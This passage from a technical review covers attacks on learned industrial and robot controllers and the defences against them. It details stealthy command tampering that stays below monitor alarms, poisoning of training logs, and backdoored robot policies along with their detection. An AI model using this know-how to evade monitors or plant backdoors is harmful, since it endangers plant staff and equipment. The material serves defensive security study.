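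Huang and colleagues also noted that few researchers had studied blocked signals, as opposed to false ones. That gap matters because an attacker can block a command without knowing anything about the policy. A robot that misses a command may repeat its last movement or stop, depending on its design, and either could be dangerous mid-step.

Simulations differ from an industrial plant in ways that could make attacks look either easier or harder. A simulated robot usually has no independent cut-outs, and its motors don't wear out. In a plant, local control loops may also absorb part of a change before it reaches the process. But a simulated robot that falls over can start again. A policy that has practised thousands of falls may recover better than one trained on records from a well-run plant, where little goes wrong.

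The attackers in these studies usually have extensive access. The strongest know the policy network or have a working copy to practise on, and many can change every command at every step. The results are therefore useful as a stress test but a poor estimate of how likely such an attack is. No recorded industrial attack is known to have needed anything close to this level of access.

The most serious omission from these experiments is a monitor. The studies of altered rewards and destinations generally limit the size of each change, if they limit anything, and don't examine whether the readings would set off an alarm. A small change can have a large, obvious effect on the machine, and a larger one can be hard to detect if it resembles ordinary disturbances. The self-driving-car study is unusual in making stealth part of the attacker's aim.

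Owners could fill part of this gap with tools they already have. Urbina and colleagues' measure of how far an undetected attacker can push a physical quantity also works for a learned policy. Meta, for example, uses a simulator to develop its cooling policies. Running the policy, its local controllers and its monitor together in such a simulator would show how warm an attacker could make a room before the alarm sounds. That temperature is more useful to the building's managers than a fall in reward.

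## What changes when the controller is learned

Some of the theory about tampering doesn't depend on the controller, so it applies unchanged when a neural network replaces a PID controller. Other parts rely on features that conventional control usually has, such as a good plant model or commands that follow predictably from the readings. Researchers have measured how a learned controller affects some of those parts and proved results about others, but for the rest they have only arguments.

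### Limits that come from the plant

Zero dynamics depend on how a plant's states, commands and sensors are connected, so every hidden motion that existed under the old controller remains under a learned policy, and retraining can't remove it. The limit on damage hidden in noise also still applies, because Bai and colleagues' theorem holds for any control law, but it requires a linear plant without zeros. A chiller plant that switches machines on and off is at best roughly linear between switches, whatever controls it.

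Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, reach a similar result without assuming a linear plant. In their setting, the next state depends partly on chance and partly on the present state and the applied command. The monitor records each state and each issued command. The evidence of tampering from one step is

zₖ = log [P̃(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ, uₖ) / P(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ, uₖ)]

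where P is the normal probability of the next state and P̃ is its probability under attack. The policy's own probability of choosing the next command appears in both cases and cancels out. A monitor can therefore use this test without knowing anything about the policy, provided it measures the full state and knows the normal probabilities.

The policy still affects how quickly evidence of tampering accumulates, because it determines which states the plant visits. A false fan command produces little evidence while the room and the incoming air are at the same temperature.

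Russo and Proutiere also bound how much reward an attacker can take away. Their bound depends on the plant's probabilities but not on the policy, so they suggest that a robust policy may not always exist and that detection may be preferable. The bound supports this only weakly because it is very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 1% less than the one before, a policy can lose at most 100. The bound is below 100 only if altering a command changes the probability of any outcome by at most about half a percentage point. In the lander experiments, training greatly affected how well a policy withstood altered commands, so an owner has reason to want both robustness and detection.

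The controller matters more when an attacker falsifies sensor readings than when they falsify commands. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) study nonlinear plants whose controllers may be neural networks that use camera images. They prove that the faster the controlled system returns to its operating point, the better an attacker's guarantee of staying hidden. A better-performing policy could therefore make false readings harder to detect. With a linear plant and a linear controller, by contrast, the design of a hidden attack doesn't depend on the controller. Their theorem doesn't cover false commands.

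### Plants without a good model

Engineers often choose learned control because nobody has a good model of the plant. Exact models become harder to obtain as networked systems grow, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data-driven control of network systems*. Residual tests need a good model, so the plants most likely to get a learned policy may also be the hardest to monitor. This is an inference, but Dong and Teixeira have measured how a poor model affects a monitor. In their simulated building, a 20% model error multiplied false alarms by at least eight.

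A conventional LQG controller already contains an observer that a monitor can reuse. An end-to-end policy, which maps images and other readings straight to commands, may have no equivalent, in which case the owner has to build one. The cooling policy falls between the two because its networks already predict the effects of its commands. A monitor could compute residuals with little extra work by comparing those predictions with later readings, but it would then share any errors in the policy's model.

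A monitor can also learn its model from logs. Wang and colleagues explain that noisy data fit a set of possible plants, so a cautious designer looks for a controller that works for all of them. A monitor designed with the same caution has to accept any response that one of those plants could produce.

In the running example, suppose the owner knows that A = 0.9 but has to estimate B, whose true value is 0.1, from one logged step. Disturbances can be as large as 0.05 degrees in either direction. If the logged command was 1 degree and its measured effect was 0.1 degrees, B could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. When the controller later issues a command of 4 degrees, the monitor has to accept any effect from 0.15 to 0.65 degrees. An attacker who adds 2 degrees to that command produces an effect of 0.55 to 0.65 degrees, which is always within the accepted range.

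If the logged command had been 10 degrees, with a measured effect of 1 degree, B would lie between 0.095 and 0.105. The monitor would then accept only 0.33 to 0.47 degrees and would always detect the tampering. Logs therefore need varied commands, which control engineers call persistency of excitation. Even months of logs contain little variety if the plant stays close to its setpoint.

Learned detectors can do well with suitable data. Wang and colleagues' survey describes one that performed about as well as detectors with a plant model. It also describes controllers that are designed from noisy records and withstand injected signals. Das and colleagues' detector does not require the distribution of the plant's random disturbances, only an upper limit on their size.

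*A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (Lari, 2025) describes software that tries to correct false sensor readings as well as find them. The software forecasts each sensor's next value, treats the difference between the forecast and the actual reading as the injected signal, and adjusts the controller's commands to compensate. It chooses between simple and complex forecasting models according to how irregular the recent data are. Of the five earlier methods Lari reviews, three work only for linear plants, and two of those three also assume the false signal is periodic or constant.

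Lari tested the framework on simulated mobile robots with tampered sensors. Like Andersson and Dán's method, the framework could mistake the effect of an altered command for a false reading. Correcting that reading would hide the error from the controller.

The lack of an explicit plant model may hinder owners more than attackers, because recent attacks, including the one in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026), use false sensor readings to evade detection without one.

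### What a normal command looks like

Given the same settings and history of readings, a PID controller always issues the same command. A second copy can therefore recalculate each command and compare it with the one that reached the actuator. Many robot policies are generative, meaning they draw their actions at random from a learned distribution. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that sampled actions can differ greatly from one moment to the next, which makes failures harder to detect.

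The usual statistics can mislead here. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Suppose it steers −1 half the time and +1 the other half. The average is 0, so a test based on distance from the average would rate a command of 0 as the most normal, even though that command would drive the robot into the obstacle.

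Römer and colleagues instead use entropy, which is low when the sampled actions form a few tight clusters and high when they are scattered. Their monitor raises an alarm only if the actions stay scattered and the observations stay unfamiliar, because either one alone can happen in a successful run. It predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

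Action chunks provide another clue. If a robot plans ten actions but executes only five before planning again, the last five of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. A large difference between the two means the policy has changed its plan. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this difference with the overall size of the planned actions in a small network that estimates the chance of failure.

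After the first quarter of a run, the detector ActProbe scored a failed run higher than a successful one in 70–83% of comparisons on tasks used to train it and 71–76% on new tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The strongest rival overall, which reads the policy's internal activity, reached 74–81% on familiar tasks but only 59–71% on new ones. ActProbe's default threshold allows up to 15% of successful runs to set off an alarm. A factory robot that repeats a task hundreds of times a day would need a much lower rate.

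Both detectors predict when a policy will fail at its task. Neither study tested altered commands, but both show that a command is hard to judge on its own. A monitor that compares the issued command with the physical response avoids this problem, since Russo and Proutiere's result holds for policies that choose actions at random. The monitor has to store the action the policy sampled, because running the policy again may produce a different one. For action chunks, it also has to record which chunk was being executed at each moment.

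### States the policy has not met

Tampering can move equipment into states the policy did not encounter in training. A proportional controller still pushes in the right direction in these states, because it applies the same formula to a deviation of 3 degrees as to one of 0.3. A neural network's output may be unrelated to the correction needed.

Khazraei and colleagues assume a limit on the error of a camera-based position estimate only near the normal operating point, where the network's training data were dense. Farther away, there may be no useful limit. According to Römer and colleagues, recent robot policies can often handle a brief departure from familiar conditions, but several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to cause errors that compound.

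Policies trained only on existing records are especially hard to assess. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) points out that such records typically contain only unaltered actions, so they can't show whether a policy would still work if its commands were changed before reaching the actuators. To learn to cope with altered commands, the policy would need records of good responses to them, and *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) describes collecting such data as usually impractical.

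The simulated attacks on learned policies show that altered commands can cause severe failures, but not whether the failures came from unfamiliar states or from other causes, such as a lack of actuator power. A useful experiment would put the equipment in the same unusual state with and without continued tampering and compare how well the policy recovers. An owner with a simulator could do this before installation.

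### Copies of the policy

Some developers publish their policies' weights, the numbers that determine a trained network's behaviour. These may not help an attacker much with a conventional attack on the plant. A zero-dynamics attacker, for example, needs a model of the plant and can ignore the controller. The cooling policy would be an exception, because a stolen copy of its networks would serve as a partial plant model.

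Published weights could help an attacker hide tampering in noise. The attacker in Bai and colleagues' theorem has to know each command the controller issues. With a copy of a deterministic policy and access to its inputs, an attacker could calculate those commands without intercepting them. This would not work if the policy drew its actions at random.

If the controller has memory, the attacker also needs to know what is in it. Chong (2022), in *Controller confidentiality for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*, proves that an attacker with models of the plant and controller but access only to the sensors can often estimate the controller's internal state accurately. One sufficient condition is that any part of the combined system that the readings don't reveal settles down by itself. The attacker's knowledge matters to defenders too. Das and colleagues, for example, designed their detector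 on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the control policy, which is false if the policy is public.

Keeping the weights secret offers only limited protection. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacked the camera input of robot policies and needed only to send images to the policy and observe the results. An attack prepared on one version of a policy was almost as effective on related versions, within 2.0–4.7 percentage points of one prepared for each version directly. Lee and colleagues' attackers likewise needed only a working copy to practise on. An owner who fine-tunes a public model should therefore assume that attackers can practise on a similar model.

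### Policies that adapt

A policy that keeps learning may compensate for tampering so well that the equipment seems normal. No known experiment has tested this on a real plant, but the equations show which signs of tampering would still be visible.

In the running example, an attacker adds 2 degrees to every command and the ordinary controller leaves the water 0.4 degrees too warm. An adaptive controller could learn to subtract 2 degrees, which would return the water exactly to its target temperature. Anyone who checked only the temperature or the policy's reward would conclude that the problem no longer existed.

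The residual would still settle at 0.33 degrees, because it doesn't depend on how the controller responds. Adaptation hides tampering from staff who watch performance, but not from a monitor that uses a fixed model and the issued commands. A monitor that also keeps learning may lose this advantage, as one of Shi and colleagues' detectors did.

Adaptation causes two further problems. The correction uses part of the actuator's range, which leaves less for a heatwave or a second fault. When the tampering stops, the learned correction remains, and the water settles 0.4 degrees too cold until the policy adapts again. An unexplained constant offset in the policy's commands is therefore worth investigating even when every temperature is on target.

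### Logs that record the wrong command

Retraining can make the effects of tampering outlast the tampering. Suppose a fault or an attacker reduces every command in the running example to a quarter of its issued size, and the log records only the issued commands. Training on that log would give an estimate of 0.025 for B instead of 0.1. To get the same result as before, the next controller would command −16 times the deviation instead of −4 times. Once the actuator recovered, the temperature would overshoot its target at every step, with each deviation 70% as large as the last.

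In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured how this kind of mismatch affects learned policies. They altered the recorded actions in 30% of the training data for three simulated robots, then tested the trained policies without interference. The table shows the policies' scores averaged over the three robots, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert.

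| Training method | Random errors in the recorded actions | Errors chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26 | 12 |
| CQL | 51 | 19 |
| IQL | 63 | 31 |
| EDAC | 77 | 33 |
| RIQL | 73 | 54 |

Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, while the other methods also estimate long-run reward. Behaviour cloning scored about 24 with clean data and did no worse with random errors, but deliberate errors halved its score. RIQL, the team's own method, reduces the influence of extreme or uncertain data and withstood deliberate errors best. Random errors are therefore a poor substitute for deliberate ones in training data, as they are in live commands.

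For IQL, Yang and colleagues also prove that the harm from corrupted data grows at most with the square root of the total corruption divided by the number of records. If the total corruption stays the same, four times as many records halve this limit. A few weeks of tampering should therefore do less harm to a policy trained on several years of records than to one that learns mainly from the latest month.

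The applied command isn't always the best one to train on. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares ways to train a policy when a safety filter changes its commands. On a simulated drone, training on the applied command improved results when the filter chose the nearest safe command, but worsened them when the filter chose a random safe one. With both filters, training on the policy's original command with a penalty for each change worked best.

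The policy should learn to work with a safety filter, since the filter will still be there when the policy is in use, but an attacker's changes should not influence the policy. The log therefore needs to record why an applied command differed from the issued one, so that staff can remove data from suspicious periods before retraining.

Accurate command records don't help if the recorded states are false. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone who alters the stored states can make any linear controller designed from them destabilize the real plant. The attacker doesn't need a plant model or knowledge of the design method. Simulations with and without noise agreed with the theory.

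Digge and colleagues point out that building a plant model first gives engineers a chance to notice inconsistent data, which they lose when they design a controller directly from the data. The theorem covers only linear plants and controllers whose sensors measure every state. Instability should also show up quickly in a supervised trial, so a short test with the old controller ready to take over would detect it, though perhaps not its cause.

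### Authentic commands that are wrong

Protecting the actuation channel doesn't help if the policy itself issues a harmful command. In Li and colleagues' BadWAM experiments, small changes to the camera images reduced one policy's success rate on simulated robot tasks from 96.5% to 43.1%. The attack didn't alter the commands after the policy issued them, so a digital signature on each command would have been valid, and the robot's movements would have matched the commands.

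The policies in that study choose actions and also predict how the scene will change, and some developers hope to use the prediction as a safety check. Li and colleagues found that the actions could go wrong while the predicted scene stayed close to normal. Their attacker altered the images digitally, and they do not claim that a printed pattern or an object in the room would have the same effect.

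A backdoor planted during training can have the same result once its trigger appears. *TMT* (2026) describes a runtime detector that looks for unusual activity inside a robot policy. The detector learned from normal runs of three tasks and then monitored other tasks under three types of backdoor attack.

| Backdoor attack | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% |
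| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% |

The detector matched or outperformed ten alternatives, but it missed about a quarter of the DropVLA runs, in which the trigger makes the robot open its gripper. For GoBA, which redirects the robot to a different goal, it stopped roughly one normal run in twelve. The detector also needs access to the policy's internal activity, which a customer may not have if a supplier runs the model remotely.

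## Which industrial defences protect a learned controller

Many industrial defences act on a command, or on the machine it moves, regardless of what issued it, so they work with a learned policy much as they did with a PID controller. Others depend on where the policy runs, how fast it issues commands or how well engineers understand the plant. Residual tests and watermarks reveal tampering, and robust training helps a policy recover from it, but none of them blocks a false command. The defences below, listed roughly in the order a command reaches them, can block a false command, limit its effect or help staff take over.

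### Safety filters and fallback controllers

Developers can penalise unsafe commands during training to discourage them, but *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that penalties do not guarantee safety at every step. A safety filter, which sits outside the policy, uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of each command and replaces an unsafe command with a safe one, often the closest available.

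The Simplex architecture can take control away from the policy. It has an advanced controller (here the policy), a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a trusted switch that decides which one controls the plant. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback doesn't have to match the policy's abilities. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops some fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

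The switch has to act while the fallback can still keep the plant safe. The states from which it can do so form the verified safe region. In the running example, suppose the water has to stay within 1 degree of its target. The fallback commands −4 times the deviation, which halves the deviation at each step, so it can recover from any state within that limit. Ignoring noise, the switch only has to check that

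|0.9x + 0.1u| ≤ 1

If the water is 0.8 degrees too warm and the policy issues +4, the next deviation would be 1.12 degrees. A Simplex switch rejects the command, and the fallback issues −3.2 instead, which lowers the deviation to 0.4 degrees. A filter that chooses the closest safe command reduces +4 to +2.8, and the deviation rises to exactly 1 degree.

Verifying a fallback in advance is much harder for a large nonlinear plant. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

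In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the switch return control to the neural network and retrains the network after an unsafe command. In such a design, if tampered commands pushed the plant towards its limit, retraining might correct the policy for errors that the attacker caused.

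In experiments, filters have worked well against a policy's own mistakes. In one *FAITH* (2026) test, a policy with no filter had a safety rate of 21.53%. In two other tests, policies that had trained with a fixed filter in place reached 99.98% and 100%. Because the tests differed, the gap doesn't measure the filter's effect. Policies that didn't learn to allow for the filter earned less reward.

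An earlier filter, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022), was the only one of four methods to avoid every violation in a pitch-control task. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the filter again prevented all violations, but its reward was slightly lower than that of the methods that sometimes broke the limit.

### Tampering downstream of the switch

An attacker who alters commands after the filter or switch has approved them bypasses the check. Switching to the fallback doesn't solve the problem, because the fallback's commands pass through the same channel.

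If the attacker adds 2 degrees after the filter has approved +2.8, the deviation reaches 1.2 degrees, which is outside the safe set. With the fallback in control, the same attack changes its −3.2 to −1.2, and the deviation falls to 0.6 degrees. But if the attacker keeps adding 6 degrees, the deviation settles at 1.2 degrees even though the switch has correctly handed control to the fallback.

Engineers can allow for tampering of a limited size. If the injected term can never exceed ā, the switch has to leave a margin:

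|0.9x + 0.1u| ≤ 1 − 0.1ā

With ā = 2, the policy may plan a deviation of at most 0.8 degrees. The fallback can guarantee safety only if ā is 5 or less, because when it starts from a deviation of 1 degree, the resulting deviation can be as large as 0.5 + 0.1ā. The limit on ā has to come from something the attacker can't alter, such as the physical range of a valve. Without such a limit, the verified region gives no assurance against tampering further down the channel.

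### Network separation

The attackers in the French refrigeration case needed only exposed controllers and weak passwords. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and two other agencies, advises owners to take operational technology off the public internet, replace default passwords and separate office networks from control networks. This advice applies to any controller, learned or not.

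A learned policy may add a new connection to the plant. The Google system that Gamble and Gao described sent commands from the cloud to each data centre. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and partner agencies, 2025) favours designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent way back in. This works for software that predicts when a generator will need maintenance, but a policy in the cloud has to send commands back. A data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, would block the policy's commands as well as an attacker's.

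Running the policy on site removes most of this conflict. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooling policy for hotels that runs and learns on one small computer in each building. Only a separate program on that computer communicates with the building management system. A single connection is easier to monitor, but anyone who takes over that program can send any command the program can.

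Separating networks does little against an insider or someone already on the control network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that people can connect networks that were meant to be isolated or leave access rules too loose. "Zero trust" means designing the system as if an intruder were already inside, so a device has to verify each request, wherever it came from.

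### Authenticated commands

A digital signature lets a device check who sent a command and whether anyone has changed it. Encryption hides the command's content, which usually matters less in a plant. CISA's zero-trust guide therefore prioritises signing. It also describes signing as safer, because a device can still read an unencrypted command after a certificate expires.

Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but many plants still don't use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises interviews that CISA held with plant owners and operators. They said upgrading a component can cost as much as it did originally, and they worried that devices would reject critical safety messages if a certificate expired. Some owners keep old equipment and add a gateway that signs its traffic, but this protects commands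 only as far as the gateway.

The link from the PLC to the actuator is often the weakest. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) notes that many sensors and actuators don't support authentication. A valve or drive without it will accept a false signal even if every message up to the PLC carried a valid signature.

Signing also takes time. According to Help Net Security, some protection messages in power systems have to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that older processors could sign them fast enough. The cooling policy decides every five minutes, so the delay would make no difference. Figure's humanoid robot issues actuator commands 1,000 times a second, which leaves one millisecond to sign, send and check each one. Physically protecting the short link between its computer and motors may be more practical.

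A signature should also cover a timestamp or counter, because otherwise an attacker could resend an old valid command. For an action chunk, it should cover the order of the actions as well.

Authentication loses most of its value once the attacker controls the sender. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the building management system could modify the policy's commands. Any change would invalidate the policy's signature, so the management system would have to sign the new command itself. An intruder who controlled that system could then sign any command. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers used the operators' own software to open breakers, so signatures wouldn't have stopped them.

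### Range and rate limits at the actuator

A range limit rejects or clips a command outside permitted values. A rate limit restricts how quickly the applied value can change. Both should be as close to the moving part as possible, in a drive's protected settings or, better, in a mechanical stop. When owners assess the effects of an attack, NIST advises them to count non-digital protection such as a pressure relief valve, which nobody can alter over a network.

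If the actuator in the running example can't apply more than 1 degree in either direction, the water stays within 1 degree of its target even when an attacker replaces every command, provided nothing else disturbs it. The limit also applies to the legitimate controller, which can cancel a disturbance of at most 0.1 degrees per step. A plant built for heatwaves needs a wider range, and an attacker can use all of that range to push the water further from its target.

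Rate limits are most useful against sudden changes. If an actuator's setting can change by only 1 degree per step, an attacker who tries to add 10 degrees at once changes the water temperature by about 0.1 degrees in that step instead of 1 degree.

In Ali and colleagues' design, fixed code lets a chilled-water valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so opening it fully from closed takes at least 50 minutes. Another rule holds the valve in position for three cycles and ignores changes of less than 2 points, which should also reduce wear. The policy has run on 104 units so far, but only in shadow mode, where the software records its commands without carrying them out.

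These limits run on the same small computer as the policy, so they do not apply to changes made to a command later. They could also slow recovery, because the software measures each change from the last command carried out, whoever issued it. If an attacker closed a valve that had been 70% open and the software registered the change, the policy would need 35 minutes to reopen it to 70%.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a house with two limits on its thermostat setpoint. A fixed software layer blocked setpoints below 17 °C, and the thermostat's firmware had its own bounds. An attacker who changed the setpoint after it left the software layer would bypass that layer's limit but not the firmware's.

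Limits inside the controller itself don't restrict what the attacker adds. Vu and Doan (2026), in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, present a learning controller for machines with limited actuators that may also receive false commands. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to lower a cost while the attacker and outside disturbances try to raise it. A smooth function keeps each of the controller's commands, u, below a limit λ. The plant, however, receives u + a, so the design guarantees only

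|u + a| ≤ λ + ā

The main result is a time limit on recovery. If V measures how far the machine is from its target, the design makes V fall at a rate of at least pV^ρ + qV^θ, with ρ below 1 and θ above 1. The θ term drives recovery far from the target and the ρ term drives it nearby. Without disturbances, the recovery time is at most

1/[p(1 − ρ)] + 1/[q(θ − 1)]

With p = q = 1, ρ = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, this is 4 time units for any starting point in the region the analysis covers. Under attacks and disturbances, the machine reaches only a neighbourhood of the target.

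The theory assumes that the false signal has finite total energy, which excludes a constant offset that never stops. It also assumes, but doesn't guarantee, that the machine stays inside a chosen operating region during learning. Vu and Doan tested the controller on a simulated two-link robot. Their design could complement a limit in the motor drive but can't replace it.

Range and rate limits don't stop harmful use of permitted on-off commands, so compressors and defrost heaters also need limits on running time and number of starts. Owners may be tempted to widen existing limits for a learned controller, because the savings may lie in settings that operators never used, but this also widens the range of commands available to an attacker.

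### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the plant to a safe state when a measured value crosses a threshold. An interlock does a similar job for one machine, for example by stopping a chiller when its water is close to freezing. Both respond to the physical condition rather than the command, so they protect against false commands, bad policies and ordinary faults.

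This protection depends on the safety system being independent of the controller. According to NIST, safety systems used to be physically separate from other controls, but some newer products combine the two to share information. The attack on the Saudi plant's safety controllers is a good reason to keep the two systems apart, and CISA's zero-trust guide recommends isolating them from each other on the network. A safety function that relies on the controller's sensor or valve isn't fully independent, even if its logic runs on a separate computer.

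A learned policy can weaken this defence without touching it, by operating closer to the limits. For a safety system that rarely has to act, the expected accident rate is roughly

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the safety system fails on one demand in 100. If the old controller let the pressure reach the threshold once in ten years, the owner could expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. If a policy lets this happen every year, the owner can expect an accident about once in 100 years, even though the threshold and the safety system haven't changed. Owners should therefore compare how often the safety system trips before and after they install a policy.

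Safety systems don't prevent wear, wasted energy or poor quality while the process stays within their thresholds. Lost communication can trigger an unnecessary shutdown, so NIST advises owners to define how far equipment can keep operating when communication is reduced or lost. The cooling plant could probably hold its last setpoints if several decisions were missed, whereas a walking robot needs a safe response within a fraction of a second.

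### Reading back the applied command

A read-back check compares the command the policy issued with the actuator's response, such as a valve's position or a motor's speed. Unlike a residual test, it doesn't need a model of the whole plant, which makes it especially useful with learned policies.

A genuine read-back of the applied command can also give a much clearer signal. In the running example, an attacker who adds 2 degrees to every command leaves a residual of only 0.33 degrees, but the read-back would differ from the policy's command by the full 2 degrees. Even a crude tolerance would catch that within one or two readings.

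The read-back check fails if the attacker can also falsify the value read back, as in Urbina and colleagues' test with the acid pump. NIST suggests a separate monitoring network for sensors and actuators in the most critical processes. A power meter on the pump, with its own connection to the monitor, would have exposed the false report. Read-back also does not detect a harmful command that the policy itself issued.

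The monitor also needs a record of legitimate changes, such as clipping or rate limiting, so that it doesn't flag them as tampering. For a setpoint, the local controller has to report the target itself as well as whether it has reached that target.

### Manual operation

People on site ended both Ukrainian blackouts by closing breakers by hand, but many plants may not be able to run for long without their control systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 people who work in industrial security. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they were partly able to do this, and 40% didn't know.

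Security leaders were far more confident. All of those who answered expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of the office network, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. But they reported that only 58% of their emergency exercises required plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to do the manual work, to attend. The leaders' sample was smaller, and the two groups answered different questions, so their answers are only roughly comparable.

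Learned control can make this problem worse. CISA and its partners warn in their joint principles that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. At Yokkaichi, the conventional system couldn't run the two valves, so manual control is the obvious fallback. But the operators may be badly out of practice after more than four years with the policy.

A learned policy usually sits on top of conventional control, so most owners have the easier option of switching back to it. The agencies advise owners to decide in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to ensure that critical equipment can switch. Neither fallback is fast enough for some machines. No person can take over from a policy that sends a thousand motor commands a second, and cutting the power to a walking robot may make it fall on someone.

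### What the guidance asks for

NIST SP 800-82, a general guide to operational technology (OT) security, recommends several layers of protection, including separated networks, independent safety systems and equipment that fails to a known state. The guide also applies to a plant with a learned policy because such a plant uses the same PLCs, drives and valves as other plants.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, divides a plant into zones with similar security needs, connected by conduits. An owner could put the policy's computer, the building management system and the safety devices in three separate zones and allow only necessary traffic between them. The standards also define four security levels, ranging from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attackers with specialist skills, extensive resources and strong motivation. These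 levels describe an attacker's abilities better than their access, so an unskilled contractor with a valid password may be more dangerous than the level suggests.

In their December 2025 principles for AI in OT, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also conclude that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

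The advice on human involvement is hard to follow literally because the cooling policy can issue 12 commands every five minutes, or 3,456 a day, and nobody could examine each one properly. It is more realistic to let the policy act alone within narrow limits and require a person to approve anything beyond them. The principles allow for something similar, in which safety thresholds or independent sensor readings prompt staff to intervene.

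The agencies also recommend logging the AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines. After an incident, investigators could then check whether the policy, a person or something else had issued a command. The guidance is voluntary. The agencies add that current international AI standards mostly address office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial equipment requires.

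### Defences by attacker, and the cooling plant

The table gives a judgement of how much protection each defence provides when it works as intended. "Corrupted policy" means the policy itself issues harmful commands.

| Defence | Outsider using an exposed device | Intruder on the control network | Insider with valid access | Tampering at a drive or its wiring | Corrupted policy | With a learned controller |
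|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter or fallback switch | None | Only upstream of the check | Only upstream of the check | None | Strong, if its plant model and readings are right | Needs a safe region verified for the plant |
| Network separation | Strong | Slows movement between zones | Little | None | None | Needs adapting if the policy runs off site |
| Signed commands | Strong, if the device checks them | Stops changes in transit | None | None | None | Unchanged at slow rates, difficult at fast ones |
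| Range and rate limits at the actuator | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm, unless the insider can change them | Only mechanical limits are reliable | Limits harm | Unchanged, but owners may widen them |
| Interlocks and safety systems | Prevents most dangerous states | Same, if isolated | Same, unless the insider can bypass them | Same, if they can cut power or flow separately | Prevents most dangerous states | Unchanged, if trips don't become more frequent |
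| Read-back | Detects | Detects, if it has its own path | Detects, but may resemble a normal override | Detects with a separate meter | None | More useful when there is no good plant model |
| Manual operation | Restores service | Restores service, if controls work locally | Restores service | Restores service, if staff can isolate the machine | Restores service | Loses value as skills fade |

The cheapest step for the cooling plant is to take the management system and the policy's computer off the public internet, which stops the least skilled attackers. Signing the policy's commands would be easy because the policy makes only one decision every five minutes, but it would protect only the link to the management system, so an intruder inside that system could still change all 12 commands.

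The chillers' own controllers therefore have to provide the next layer of defence. They should reject water setpoints outside a range such as 5 to 10 °C. They should also enforce a minimum time between starts, because a range limit has no effect on on-off commands. Changing the freezing and high-pressure cut-outs should require someone to be at the machine. A contractor may still have that access, so a second person should check the settings after maintenance.

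The obvious fallback is the conventional control program in the management system. It would work well against a faulty or corrupted policy, but it would fail against an intruder in the management system, because its commands would come from the compromised computer. Staff would then need to disconnect the chillers from the network and run each one from its own panel. They should practise this on a warm day, when mistakes show up quickly, but before a heatwave makes mistakes dangerous.

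Separate power meters on the compressors would show whether the machines were running when they should be, but they would be less reliable at detecting a false setpoint within the permitted range. Reading back the setpoint from the chiller and comparing it with the one the policy issued would be a better check, as long as the intruder couldn't alter that reading too.
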